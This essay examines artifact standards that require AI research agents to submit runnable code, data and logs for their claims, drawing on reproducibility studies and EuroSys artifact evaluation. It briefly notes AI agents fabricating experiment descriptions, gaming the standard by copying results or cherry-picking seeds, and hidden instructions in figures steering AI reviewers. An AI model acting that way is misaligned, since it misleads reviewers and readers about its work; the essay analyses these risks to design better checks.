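# Requiring AI research agents to deliver executable evidence for their claims

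## What an artifact standard would ask of a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and reports the findings with little human help. The best-known examples work in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs, so the agent can write an experiment, run it and describe the outcome in a paper. But a language model can also write a convincing description of an experiment that never took place. One proposed remedy is an artifact standard, under which an agent's claim counts only if it comes with code, data and logs that let someone else regenerate the result.

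The question is pressing because agents can produce so many papers. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, report that a complete paper from one early system, The AI Scientist, cost roughly $15, and that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of running continuously. Ordinary peer review is a poor filter for output on this scale. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, does not ask its reviewers to verify every line of a paper. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a rerun of the process would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and mention only the acceptances. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers,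 according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

### The rule

An artifact standard has to settle who submits what, who runs it, and what follows when the run fails. In full, it goes like this:

- With each claim, the agent submits an artifact, meaning the code, data, configuration, logs and instructions behind the result. The instructions give one command that regenerates the result, and they fix in advance how far a regenerated number may stray from the reported one.
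- Someone other than the agent runs that command and compares the output with the claim. This can be a person or a separate AI system. The evaluator does not repair the code.
- If the command fails, or the output falls outside the tolerance, the evaluator does not accept the claim. The agent may fix the artifact and try again. Until then the claim is unsupported, which is different from false.

An artifact that passes is executable evidence.

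The demand for a single command and no repairs follows a grading scale in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on an open-source AI research assistant. The top score, 4, requires one documented entry point that regenerates the main result within preset tolerances. A 3 allows a trivial fix, such as correcting a file path. A 2 means substantial setup or only partial regeneration, with the central result still recoverable, and a 1 means that fragments run but the main result cannot be regenerated. Anyone who adopts an artifact standard has to choose a minimum score. Requiring a 4 would reject some sound claims because of errors as small as a misnamed folder, but if a 2 were enough, evaluators would have to do much of the agent's work.

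One contest has already tried something close to the rule. Claw4S's *Make Agent4S Great Again* invited entries by April 2026, each consisting of a step-by-step workflow that an AI agent can execute and a research note of one to four pages. An agent runs the workflow from start to finish and scores it, and human chairs make the final decision. Executability and reproducibility carry half of the score and scientific rigor a fifth. An artifact standard is stricter because it makes regeneration a condition of entry rather than a source of points. It is also far from normal practice. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* describes submitting artifacts as optional, even at ACM's own 2026 conference on agentic systems.

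### Claims, artifacts and badges

A claim here is a statement definite enough for evidence to count against it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a file format for agent research in which every claim has separate fields for the assertion, the conditions under which it holds, what would disprove it, and the experiments that support it. A hypothetical claim might be "method A beats method B by 3 points over five seeds," where a seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds to learn how much of a result is luck. For this claim, the conditions field would name the dataset and the model size, and the disproof field might read "an average gap below 2 points."

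The vocabulary for checking such claims comes largely from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computer science journals and conference proceedings. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated. Software, input data, raw results and analysis scripts all qualify.

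Reproduction means obtaining a paper's result again with the authors' own artifact, while replication means obtaining it again with independently made code or data. ACM originally used the terms the other way round. In the first edition of its badging policy, "Results Replicated" meant that another team had used the authors' files, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had worked without them. ACM swapped the terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It did not change existing badges, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "reproduced" badge today.

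An artifact standard requires only reproduction, which is the weaker of the two tests because a bug in the authors' code will usually still be there when someone else runs it.

ACM's badges are marks on a published paper, and computer systems conferences use three of them. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for those conferences, gives the criteria in plain terms:

- Artifacts Available: the files sit in a permanent public place, with a stable reference to the exact version. Nothing about them has to work.
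- Artifacts Functional: independent evaluators find the files documented, complete and runnable. The files need not be public.
- Results Reproduced: the evaluators obtain the paper's main results themselves, on the same or a comparable setup and within an allowed tolerance.

D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that a paper can hold any combination of the badges, so a paper can have an "available" badge even if its code crashes on the first line.

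### Four questions behind "it runs"

People can mean quite different things when they say an artifact "runs". Suppose the agent's paper reports the 3-point advantage of method A, which is the average of gaps of 3.2, 1.2, 4.9, 2.4 and 3.3 points across five seeds.

The evaluator checks that the artifact is there by following the link and looking for the training code for both methods, the dataset, the settings and the five seeds. A repository with code for A but not for B fails this check, because the claim is about a difference between them. The files can also be present when something they depend on is gone. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that four oral papers at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun those experiments now.

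The evaluator runs the command to check whether the artifact executes, but the result is only weak evidence for or against the claim. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists missing datasets, unavailable model checkpoints, obsolete software dependencies and excessive computing needs as things that can block a rerun even when the implementation is correct. A script can also finish without an error whether it trained ten models or none.

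The output should match the report, but requiring exact equality is usually too strict. ACM's policy calls for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and ACM SIGMOD, its database research group, looks for the same overall behavior, for instance that one algorithm is still significantly faster than another. In the example, an evaluator might accept any average gap between 2.5 and 3.5. But a script can also produce a matching number by reading "3.0" from a stored file and printing it. Deleting that file before the run would expose this, as would checking the logs for the ten training runs that should be there.

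Reproducing a result doesn't show that the experiment tests the claim. If the evaluator deletes the stored results, trains everything from scratch and gets 3.0 again, the claim can still be wrong. The agent may have tuned A over fifty settings and left B on its defaults. It may have run twenty seeds and kept the five that favored A. Or the code labeled "method A" may implement something else, a failure that Kong and colleagues also describe in generated research code. In all three cases, the artifact regenerates the same number on every run. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it.

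The badges cover the earlier questions reasonably well but barely address the last. According to *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), artifact reviewers typically check whether files are accessible, documented and executable in reasonable time, and their findings rarely affect whether anyone considers the paper's claims substantiated. This gap matters for research agents. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, objecting among other things that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Rerunning the agents' code would not reveal most of the problems, though the study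 covers only two papers and models from mid-2026 in a fast-moving field.

### What agent systems release now

Current systems are far from meeting such a rule. For the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues read the full papers of 24 runnable systems and recorded what each had made public. Twenty (83%) released code, but only nine (38%) released seeds or execution traces. All nine also released code, so eleven systems released code with neither. The survey defines a trace as the seed together with the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct a run.

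The example shows why the missing files matter. An evaluator who has the code but not the seeds has to pick five new ones. Suppose the average gap is then 1.9 points instead of the reported 3.0. The five original gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.35, so two five-seed averages would typically differ by around 0.9 from luck alone, and the new result neither confirms nor refutes the reported one. With the original seeds, the evaluator could expect nearly the same five gaps, apart from hardware effects, and a shortfall of a full point would need explaining.

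The problem is worse when a language model is part of the experiment, for example because it labels the data or grades the answers. The model's output can change between calls, and the provider may withdraw the model. There may then be nothing left to execute, leaving the log as the only evidence of what happened. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) therefore advises researchers to keep quantitative results as independent as possible of any particular model's output, and to track the data, scripts and outputs so that others can recover the results without the AI.

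Ding and colleagues worked from public materials and did not test whether any repository runs, so some of the code counted in the 83% may not work. The sample is also small and includes five systems from chemistry and materials science. Excluding those five raises the share with seeds or traces only to 42%.

Better records are possible even at scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies. Their ledger traces 1.92 million figures from the studies back to the saved results they came from. This is provenance, a record of the run, data and settings that produced a given number. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, makes provenance a research priority for automated laboratories as well.

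### The case for the rule, and three doubts

Supporters can point out that a research agent already has everything the rule requires. It wrote and ran the code, so saving the logs takes little effort, whereas a human team may have to clean up years of scripts it only partly remembers. The rule also gives automated checkers firmer evidence than prose. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, consider it infeasible to check thousands of AI-written policy papers by hand. On their benchmark, the best automated checkers improved from catching around 30% of errors to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026, though the 99% figure comes from a test set with one error per paper.

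An artifact standard would also be fairer to researchers accused of errors. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author had AI agents audit the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and published a summary of alleged errors. Kelkar (2026) notes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the anonymous author shared neither data nor code, so nobody could check the audit. Under an artifact standard, the accusation would have had no standing until the author released both.

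One of three doubts about such a standard is cost, because somebody has to pay for the second run. If the original run took a week on expensive processors, the second may take another week. D'Elia and colleagues, who chaired artifact evaluation at the EuroSys systems conference, report that some artifacts need hardware so specialized that they can run only on the authors' own machines, which also makes the check less independent.

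Agents could also game the standard. Rewarding passing runs gives them a reason to copy results, or to attach evidence to easy claims and leave the important one in prose. Human authors already have some of this freedom, since at EuroSys they propose the list of claims that evaluators check. AI evaluators may also be open to manipulation. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points to cases in which instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers.

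The last doubt is that some claims can't be settled by running code. Rerunning a script will not show that an idea is new or that a finding matters, and D'Elia and colleagues give survey results as an example of evidence that is unreproducible by design. The same problem arises in physical science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of newly synthesized compounds, many of which turned out on later analysis to be ordered versions of known disordered phases. The laboratory's automated analysis fell below the quality a human expert would accept, and rerunning it would presumably have produced the same list of compounds.

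## How often published code runs when strangers try it

Researchers have shared code alongside papers for decades, and several teams have measured what happens when outsiders try to use it. Their results show how often the artifacts behind ordinary human-written papers fail and what usually goes wrong, which provides a baseline for an artifact standard.

### The Arizona study

The best-known measurement grew out of a request that two computer scientists at the University of Arizona made in 2012. They thought they could defeat the analysis in a recent security paper and emailed its authors to ask for the software, but nobody replied. They then tried to rebuild the system from the paper, but the paper left a variable undefined. The authors' university could not find the source code on its systems and asked for $2,263.66 to search for and release the authors' emails.

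Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, then asked how typical this was. They took 601 papers from the latest editions of eight conferences and five journals, nearly all from 2012. They dropped papers with no code behind the results, papers that needed unusual hardware, and some others so that no author would get more than one request.

For the remaining papers, student assistants looked for the code in the paper, on the authors' websites and in public repositories. If that failed, the team emailed every author it could find an address for, and sent reminders. The team counted code as unavailable if only part of it arrived, if it took more than two months to arrive, or if the authors wanted a signed license first.

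The assistants then tried to build each system, which means turning the source code into a program that a computer can start. One assistant had 30 minutes. If that attempt failed, another had unlimited time. Finally, the team surveyed the authors and asked those whose code had failed whether it ought to build. The cumulative results were:

- 32.3% of the papers had code that built within 30 minutes.
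- 48.3% had code that built once the time limit was gone.
- 54.0% had code that either built or, according to its authors, would build with reasonable effort. Only 59.5% of authors answered the survey, which held this figure down.

For the other 46%, the team either never obtained the code or could not build it and had no assurance from the authors that it would build. The authors who refused gave mostly mundane reasons. One had lost the code when three disks crashed at once. In another group, only a student who had since left knew how to operate the prototype. A third researcher had stopped sharing because his group was spending more time helping outsiders than doing its own work. These replies don't show whether the published results were right.

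Checking that code builds is a much weaker test than reproducing a paper's results. A program that builds may crash as soon as it starts, lack its input data, or print different numbers from the ones in the paper, and the Arizona team did not check for any of these problems. It may also be a different version from the one used for the paper. Of 177 authors who answered a question about versions, 83.1% said the published code was the same as the code behind the paper, apart from minor bug fixes, and 4.5% said they could no longer supply the right version.

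The Arizona figures count builds, but people still quote them as if they measured reproduction. *Artifact Evaluation for Distributed Systems* (Saleh Sedghpour, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) says the Arizona researchers could reproduce 32.3% of published results without contacting authors and 48.3% after contacting them. The increase came from giving the assistants more time. The same paper describes the test correctly a few lines later.

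A failed build can also be the tester's fault. After the Arizona team released its first results, researchers at Brown University invited volunteers to check them, allowing only small and reasonable changes to the code. *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* lists 34 systems that the volunteers built after the Arizona team had marked them as not building. The volunteers confirmed only two failures. That is a lot of wrong verdicts for a test as simple as building, but 34 out of 36 is not an error rate, because the volunteers probably started with the verdicts they distrusted and nobody re-examined 63 other reported failures.

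### Running the code

Later teams ran the code. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 2,109 packages from Harvard Dataverse, a public repository that mostly serves social scientists. The packages held 9,078 files in R, a statistics language. An automated system tried each file under three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran under any of them. At first, about 25% of the files ran. After a script repaired common problems, such as folder paths that existed only on the author's computer, 40% did. The abstract gives a failure rate of 56% after these repairs, but the counts in the results table work out to 60%.

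These rates exclude files that ran past the time limit of one hour per file and five hours per package. Without the repairs, 12% of the files finished, 38% crashed and 50% ran out of time. Some of the crashes were artifacts of the test. The system could not tell what order to run the files in, so a file that needed another file's output might run too early and fail.

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) were also able to compare results. A Jupyter notebook is a document that holds code, explanations and the output from the author's last run, so a program can rerun the code and compare the outputs. They attempted 15,817 notebooks that came with a list of required software libraries. The libraries installed for 10,388 notebooks, but only 1,203 ran to the end. Of these, 879 gave identical results and 324 gave different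 ones. The notebooks with identical results were 73% of those that ran to the end, but fewer than 6% of those attempted.

Both studies relied on automation, but a person can often fix in minutes a problem that stops a script. In the newest large study, *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (Muttakin, Mondal and Roy, 2026), people ran the code. The researchers looked at all 1,372 research papers from ten years of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. They found 796 with an accessible package containing something to run, and sampled 100 of those. An experienced developer tried each package, spending up to four hours on troubleshooting where the documentation was poor, and a second developer retried the failures. The work took about 650 hours, or six and a half hours per package.

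Forty packages ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run. Of the 40 that ran completely, only 14 reproduced the paper's results, 12 produced different output and two produced nothing. The developers couldn't tell whether the other 12 had reproduced the results, because the authors had not explained how to get from the output to the numbers in the paper.

The second developer retried all 37 packages on which his colleague had failed and, in contrast with the Brown re-check, got only one partly working. The tester's skill therefore explains few of these failures, although the original authors might have done better than either developer.

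| Study | What the team tried | Built or ran | Matched the reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | Systems papers backed by code | 48% built | Not tested |
| Trisovic and colleagues | 3,830 R files, without time-outs or repairs | 25% | Compared for three packages only |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 notebooks | 8% | 6% |
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 packages, with repairs | 40% | 14% |

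The rows aren't directly comparable, because a package may contain dozens of files and the teams allowed different amounts of repair. The ICSE study comes closest to the test an artifact standard would impose. Its developers reproduced eight of the 100 packages without changing anything, five more after minor changes and one after major work. If evaluators weren't allowed to repair the code, only the first eight would pass.

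Newer code is not consistently more likely to run. Seven of the 22 ICSE packages from 2024 ran completely, compared with eight of the 11 from 2021. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers 18 artifacts from a very recent field, the use of language models to confirm security vulnerabilities. Only ten completed the run their authors had specified, even though the testers could install missing libraries.

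### Papers that had already earned badges

In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) tested papers whose artifacts a committee had already inspected. They did this while building Artisan-Bench, a set of tasks for Artisan, their agent that writes reproduction scripts. They began with 114 papers from four software engineering conferences in 2024, all with ACM badges for available and reusable artifacts. "Reusable" is a step above "functional," but neither badge requires anyone to have reproduced the results.

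They ended up with 23 papers. It would be easy to conclude that 80% of the badged artifacts had failed, but most of the exclusions were about scope:

- 42 artifacts did not mention Docker, a tool that packages a program together with its libraries and operating system files.
- Nine depended on outside services that are not freely open, such as OpenAI's models.
- 19 needed graphics processors or other special hardware.
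- 12 reported running times that did not fit an eight-hour limit.

Nobody had tried to reproduce these 82 papers, so they count neither as successes nor as failures. Baek then attempted the remaining 32 by hand, with eight hours for each. For nine (28%), he could not reproduce a single table. Two lacked datasets, two lacked raw data, two lacked the scripts that generated the results, two gave output that changed from run to run, and one relied on a Docker image he could not access. The two with changing output arguably belong with the papers excluded as out of scope, because the benchmark accepted only experiments that give the same answer every time. Without them, seven of 30 papers failed.

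The standard for the 23 successes was also fairly low, since a paper needed only one reproducible table. Six other tables in those papers could not be reproduced, and 15 of the 60 tables in the benchmark were only partly reproducible. For half of the 60, the hand-written script starts from raw data saved in the artifact and skips the slow experiment that produced it.

A 72% success rate is still far above the 14% in the ICSE study. The badges may explain part of the gap, but the filters may too, because they selected recent, short and predictable experiments that their authors had already packaged in Docker.

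### Why the runs fail

The causes in these studies fall into five groups: missing parts, decayed dependencies, unavailable hardware, randomness and real errors.

Missing parts account for six of the nine Artisan-Bench failures. Instructions can be missing too, and in the ICSE study only 7% of the packages without usable documentation ran completely. Of the 1,085 ICSE papers that linked to an artifact, 144 had links that no longer worked. It can also be hard for an outsider to tell that something is missing. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of machine learning artifacts, describes an AI agent that searched 6,377 lines of code for a measurement routine that the authors had never released.

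A dependency is outside software that the code needs, usually a library. Dependencies decay when a library changes or disappears after publication. R installs the latest version of a library by default, so a script from 2016 may fail with a library version from 2020. Library errors stopped 6,588 of the biomedical notebooks, and another 5,429 failed during installation. Error messages often don't show whether the author forgot to list a library or the library has since changed, so these failures are hard to distinguish from those caused by missing parts. A Docker image prevents much of this decay, but only while people can still download it.

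Whether evaluators have the hardware to run the code depends partly on their budget. One table in the Artisan-Bench papers needed 400 GB of memory. Experiments on distributed systems, in which many machines work together, may need a whole cluster, and some rely on features that only certain machines have, such as built-in counters for power consumption. Simulating a smaller cluster costs less but doesn't test quite the same thing as the original experiment.

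Randomness comes from both the code's random choices and the machine. D'Elia and colleagues point out that room temperature can affect a processor's clock speed, so two runs of the same program on the same computer can give slightly different timings. Fixing the random seed does not remove these differences.

An artifact standard most needs to catch real errors, but even these may not invalidate the paper's claim. Baek and Pradel describe a paper that reports p-values (a measure of how surprising a result would be by chance) after correcting them for the number of tests. The released code saved the values before the correction, so rerunning it would produce numbers that disagreed with the paper. Applying the correction to the output recovers the published table, so the mistake was in the artifact. In another artifact, a script for counting changed lines of code had a stray plus sign and left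 a term out of a sum.

They found 20 errors in papers or artifacts this way, all in papers whose code they had managed to run. They found none in the nine papers that failed completely, because a missing dataset keeps people from detecting mistakes as well as from confirming correct results.

### What a failed run says about the claim

*ReproBridge* offers the most direct evidence that packaging alone can determine whether an attempt to reproduce a result succeeds. AI agents attempted the same tasks with the artifacts as released and with reorganized versions that spelled out how to run each experiment but left the papers' claims unchanged. With the reorganized versions, 348 attempts that had produced the wrong number succeeded, as did 210 that had not run at all. Another 136 attempts succeeded with the original artifact but failed with the reorganized one.

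A failed run is evidence against a claim only if false claims fail more often than true ones. Suppose that 10% of the claims in some field are false, that 70% of false claims fail a rerun, and that 60% of true claims fail too, which is the share of ICSE packages that did not run completely. Among 1,000 claims, 70 false ones and 540 true ones would fail. The chance that a failed claim is false would be 70 out of 610, or 11%, barely more than the 10% before the rerun.

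The calculation could come out differently for research agents. If an agent packages its experiment well, an evaluator can rerun it the same day, before anything it depends on changes. Suppose this cut the failure rate for true claims to 5% and left everything else the same. Then 45 true claims and 70 false ones would fail, so 61% of the failed claims would be false. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for agents. But they show why an artifact standard has to specify the packaging in detail, because a failed run is stronger evidence that a claim is false when fewer other problems could have caused the failure.

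## EuroSys: five years of voluntary artifact evaluation

Authors could have fixed many of the failures described so far, such as a missing dataset or an unlisted library, if someone had told them in time. In artifact evaluation, a committee tries out the code and data behind a paper after a conference has accepted it, while the authors can still answer questions and fix problems. EuroSys, a large conference on computer systems, introduced the process in 2021, and its chairs have since published five years of figures and a list of recurring problems.

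### A cautious start in 2011

The first artifact evaluation that D'Elia and colleagues know of took place at ESEC/FSE 2011, a software engineering conference, though ACM SIGMOD had begun checking the repeatability of database experiments in 2008. Krishnamurthi, who helped organize the 2011 evaluation, describes the planning in *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* (2012). Some of the senior researchers he consulted feared that it would be unfair to authors, cost too much, or drive people away from the conference.

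The organizers therefore made evaluation as low-risk for authors as they could. It started only after the paper decisions were public, so a bad artifact could not get a paper rejected. Authors did not have to release anything publicly, and they could keep a negative verdict private. The evaluators judged each artifact only against the paper's claims, even if they thought the claims were too modest or the paper was wrong.

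The committee consisted of 12 PhD students and recent graduates. Krishnamurthi expected them to know current software tools better than senior professors and to have more time. Two of them examined each artifact.

Krishnamurthi reports that 14 of the 34 accepted papers came with an artifact, and seven of those met or exceeded expectations. Some of the other seven had trivial faults, such as a student sending the wrong version. Several authors sent corrected artifacts within a day or two of the verdict, but the committee had already disbanded.

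EuroSys kept most of this design. Participation is voluntary, the evaluators are mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, and their verdict does not affect acceptance. The main change is that authors can now make corrections during the evaluation.

### From submission to badge

Authors have about two weeks after acceptance to submit an artifact. They choose which of the three badges to apply for (available, functional or results reproduced) and send the accepted paper with an appendix that follows a fixed template. The appendix lists the hardware and software the artifact needs, the main claims it supports, and the experiment behind each claim. An invented entry might read: "Claim 2: our file system writes small files twice as fast as the standard one. Run the script for Figure 6, which takes four hours, and expect a speedup between 1.8 and 2.2."

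Evaluators then bid for artifacts in their own area. Pirelli's *chair guide*, which draws on his experience as a co-chair in 2022, recommends four evaluators per artifact, so that three reviews remain if one evaluator drops out. It also recommends at most two full evaluations per person, because heavier loads have led to poor reviews or overworked evaluators.

The next stage is called "kick the tires". The evaluators download the artifact, try to install it and check that they have the hardware it needs, but they don't test any claims yet. If a data file is missing or the login to the authors' cluster doesn't work, the evaluators and authors find out early enough to fix it. Pirelli also has the evaluators agree during this stage on which results they will reproduce for each claim.

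In the full evaluation, the evaluators run the experiments and write reviews, which the authors can read immediately. Evaluators and authors exchange messages through the submission system without revealing the evaluators' names. Authors may fix bugs and improve the documentation until the deadline. In 2022, the EuroSys chairs counted 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artifacts, or about 30 comments per artifact.

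Finally, the evaluators agree on whether to award each badge the authors requested. The authors deposit the final version in a permanent archive, and the badges appear on the first page of the paper.

The artifact standard set out at the start would be much less forgiving than EuroSys, where evaluators tell authors what is broken and then try again. *For Reviewers*, the 2027 committee page of ASPLOS, a neighboring conference on computer architecture and systems, says the aim is to help authors pass rather than to fail problematic artifacts. A badge therefore describes an artifact after its authors have had evaluators' help in fixing it. The papers can benefit too. *Artifact evaluation, present and future*, Pirelli's post on the blog of SIGOPS, ACM's operating systems group, reports that evaluators in 2022 found bugs that forced small changes to some papers' results, though all the claims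 still held.

The time for artifact evaluation has shrunk. Up to spring 2024, the main rounds left six to nine weeks between the artifact deadline and the decision. Since autumn 2024, they have left 18 to 20 days, including the initial kick-the-tires check. The chairs can't easily extend this, because evaluation has to fit between a paper's acceptance and its final deadline for publication. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors start packaging their artifacts earlier, once their paper has passed the first round of peer review. They acknowledge that some authors would then spend weeks on artifacts for papers that the conference later rejects.

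### How many artifacts passed

EuroSys awarded 161 "available", 136 "functional" and 75 "reproduced" badges from 2021 to 2025. The yearly counts in the table are from D'Elia and colleagues, except for the last column, which is the number of "reproduced" badges divided by the success rate they report for each year.

| Year | Accepted papers | Artifacts submitted | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Applied for "reproduced" (estimate) |
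|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 | 17 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 | 110 |

The 75 "reproduced" badges amount to 26% of accepted papers, 45% of submitted artifacts, or about 68% of the artifacts whose authors applied for that badge. The EuroSys paper mixes up these shares in two places. Its introduction puts the share of accepted papers "considered reproducible" at around 50%, but the counts for 2025 give 25%. Later it says that an average of 47% of the participating papers applied for the badge, but according to the counts, that is the share that received it, and about two thirds applied.

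Few of the 218 papers without the badge failed a test, so the 26% figure does not show how many papers would meet an artifact standard that applied to all of them. Of the 218, 128 had no artifact in the evaluation process, about 55 had one whose authors did not ask for the results to be reproduced, and about 35 applied for the badge and did not get it. Twelve of those 35 came from 2023, when evaluators struggled with very long experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging.

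Nobody knows how the 183 papers that never applied would have done. Authors who expect trouble are less likely to volunteer, so the 68% success rate is probably higher than a compulsory check would produce. The rate is also far above the 14 in 100 that outside developers achieved with ICSE packages, but those developers worked without the authors' help, on packages up to ten years old, and nobody had picked out the claims for them in advance.

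More recent results look similar. For the 2026 conference, sysartifacts' *Results* lists 54 artifacts with the "available" and "functional" badges, 29 of which also had their results reproduced.

### What it costs the evaluators

The committee averaged 64 members, and each artifact received about three reviews. D'Elia and colleagues say the 2025 committee had 98 members, but their table lists 93, and only 93 fits that average.

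EuroSys doesn't publish the hours its evaluators work, so any total is an estimate. ASPLOS expects each evaluator to spend 10 to 15 hours on two or three artifacts, or 3.3 to 7.5 hours on each. At that rate, three reviews for each of the 45 EuroSys artifacts of 2025 (135 reviews) would take roughly 450 to 1,010 hours.

EuroSys itself gave a higher estimate, telling applicants in its *Call for AEC Members* for 2025 (artifact evaluation committee) that each evaluation would take around 10 to 20 hours. At that rate, the year's evaluations would take 1,350 to 2,700 hours, or 34 to 68 working weeks of 40 hours.

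Both rates come from recruitment notices and were never checked against time sheets. The ICSE testers needed six and a half hours per package, and one evaluator in a survey of software engineering researchers thought nobody could devote more than a day to an artifact. At around eight hours per review, the 2025 round would have taken about 1,100 hours, though some artifacts surely took much longer.

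Volunteers could not keep up with research agents at this pace. The FARS system produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Giving each paper three eight-hour reviews would take about 2,400 hours, which is more than ten people could do in that time even if they worked day and night.

Even with these hours, evaluators don't always finish testing an artifact. In *Getting Research Software to Work*, Dahlgren followed the evaluation of 28 artifacts at OOPSLA 2019, a programming languages conference. Evaluators ran into problems with 24 of them. Fifteen had tests that took hours or days, and for nine of those the evaluators ran out of time before they could test everything. EuroSys evaluators now have less than three weeks, so if an experiment runs for a week, they have time for at most one more attempt.

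Experienced evaluators are also scarce. EuroSys welcomes even first-year PhD students to its 2026 committee, and only 11 of the 2025 evaluators had also served in 2024. Researchers discussed artifact evaluation in 2023 at HotOS, an operating systems workshop. In *HotOS XIX Panel Report*, De Viti, Pirelli and Anand (2023) record the view that some students lack the expertise to test reproducibility thoroughly and learn little from the many hours they put in.

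### What it costs the authors

Estimates of how long authors need to prepare an artifact vary even more. POPL, another programming languages conference, told authors in 2024 to expect at least two or three working days for packaging. Participants at HotOS said some students might spend months on it.

For *Understanding and improving artifact sharing in software engineering research*, Timperley, Herckis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 researchers. Most valued artifacts in principle, but a common theme was that preparing them wasn't worth the effort, especially when a committee would evaluate them. One wrote that "the time required to submit to an artifact track is not rewarded enough". Others described the work of making code run on machines they had never seen, or said they did not know what standard the evaluators would apply. The survey identified the range of complaints but was not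 designed to measure how common each was.

Some authors had reasons beyond the workload. They worried that messy code would hurt their reputation, that a competitor would use their data first, or that somebody would find a mistake. One respondent kept an artifact back partly for fear that the analysis was wrong. A voluntary process will miss the papers whose authors feel this way, which are the ones that most need checking.

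At EuroSys 2022, 12 of the 45 accepted papers came without an artifact. When the chairs asked why, the authors said they had lacked the time or weren't allowed to share their hardware, code or data.

A badge may lead to more citations. Childers and Chrysanthis (2017), in *Artifact Evaluation: Is it a Real Incentive?*, found that papers that had passed artifact evaluation were cited more on average than other papers at the same conferences. They caution that the difference may exist because authors who volunteer are more active or better known.

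A research agent has no thesis to protect, but the company that runs it may still want to keep its data or code private.

### How a weak artifact can earn a badge

Suppose a paper presents a new storage system. According to the paper, the system is twice as fast as its rival on a single machine, stays fast on a cluster of 100 machines, and loses no data in a crash.

The authors decide which of these claims go into the appendix. If they list only the speed on one machine, the evaluators will run that experiment, measure a factor of two, and award "Results Reproduced". Nobody has tested the claims about the cluster or the crash, and a reader who sees the badge on the first page has no reason to suspect this. D'Elia and colleagues write that committees usually award badges after evaluating only some of a paper's experiments, and that ACM's definition does not require all the major claims to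 hold. Several times, evaluators asked authors why they had left out something important. The chairs could do little more than mediate, because they didn't know the papers well enough to judge who was right.

The paper's reviewers would know which claims led them to accept it, but they don't talk to the artifact evaluators. The reviewers may have accepted the storage paper only because of the cluster experiment, in which case the evaluators are checking a claim that hardly mattered to the decision. The evaluators don't report back to the reviewers either, and if they find that an experiment fails, the paper still appears, but without the badge.

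EuroSys tried a partial fix in 2022. For some papers, the reviewers summarized the main claims and sent them to the evaluators, who found this useful but sometimes struggled to match the summary to the authors' own list. D'Elia and colleagues want to make the exchange routine. Authors would list their claims when they submit the paper, the reviewers would comment on the list and name the experiments they expect the artifact to reproduce, and the evaluators would receive both. In a stricter version, the paper itself would state which results its artifact reproduces. If the artifact then failed to reproduce them, the reviewers would have to decide whether to still accept the paper.

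An artifact standard for agents would need a similar arrangement. Either someone other than the agent would list the paper's claims, or any claim missing from the agent's list would count as unsupported.

Now suppose the authors do include the cluster experiment, but it runs only on their own cluster. The evaluators log in remotely, start the script and get the right graph. The script may depend on a library or setting that is on that cluster but not in the artifact, so it could fail everywhere else. The evaluators also have to trust the authors about what the machines are doing, and a dishonest author could show them stored results.

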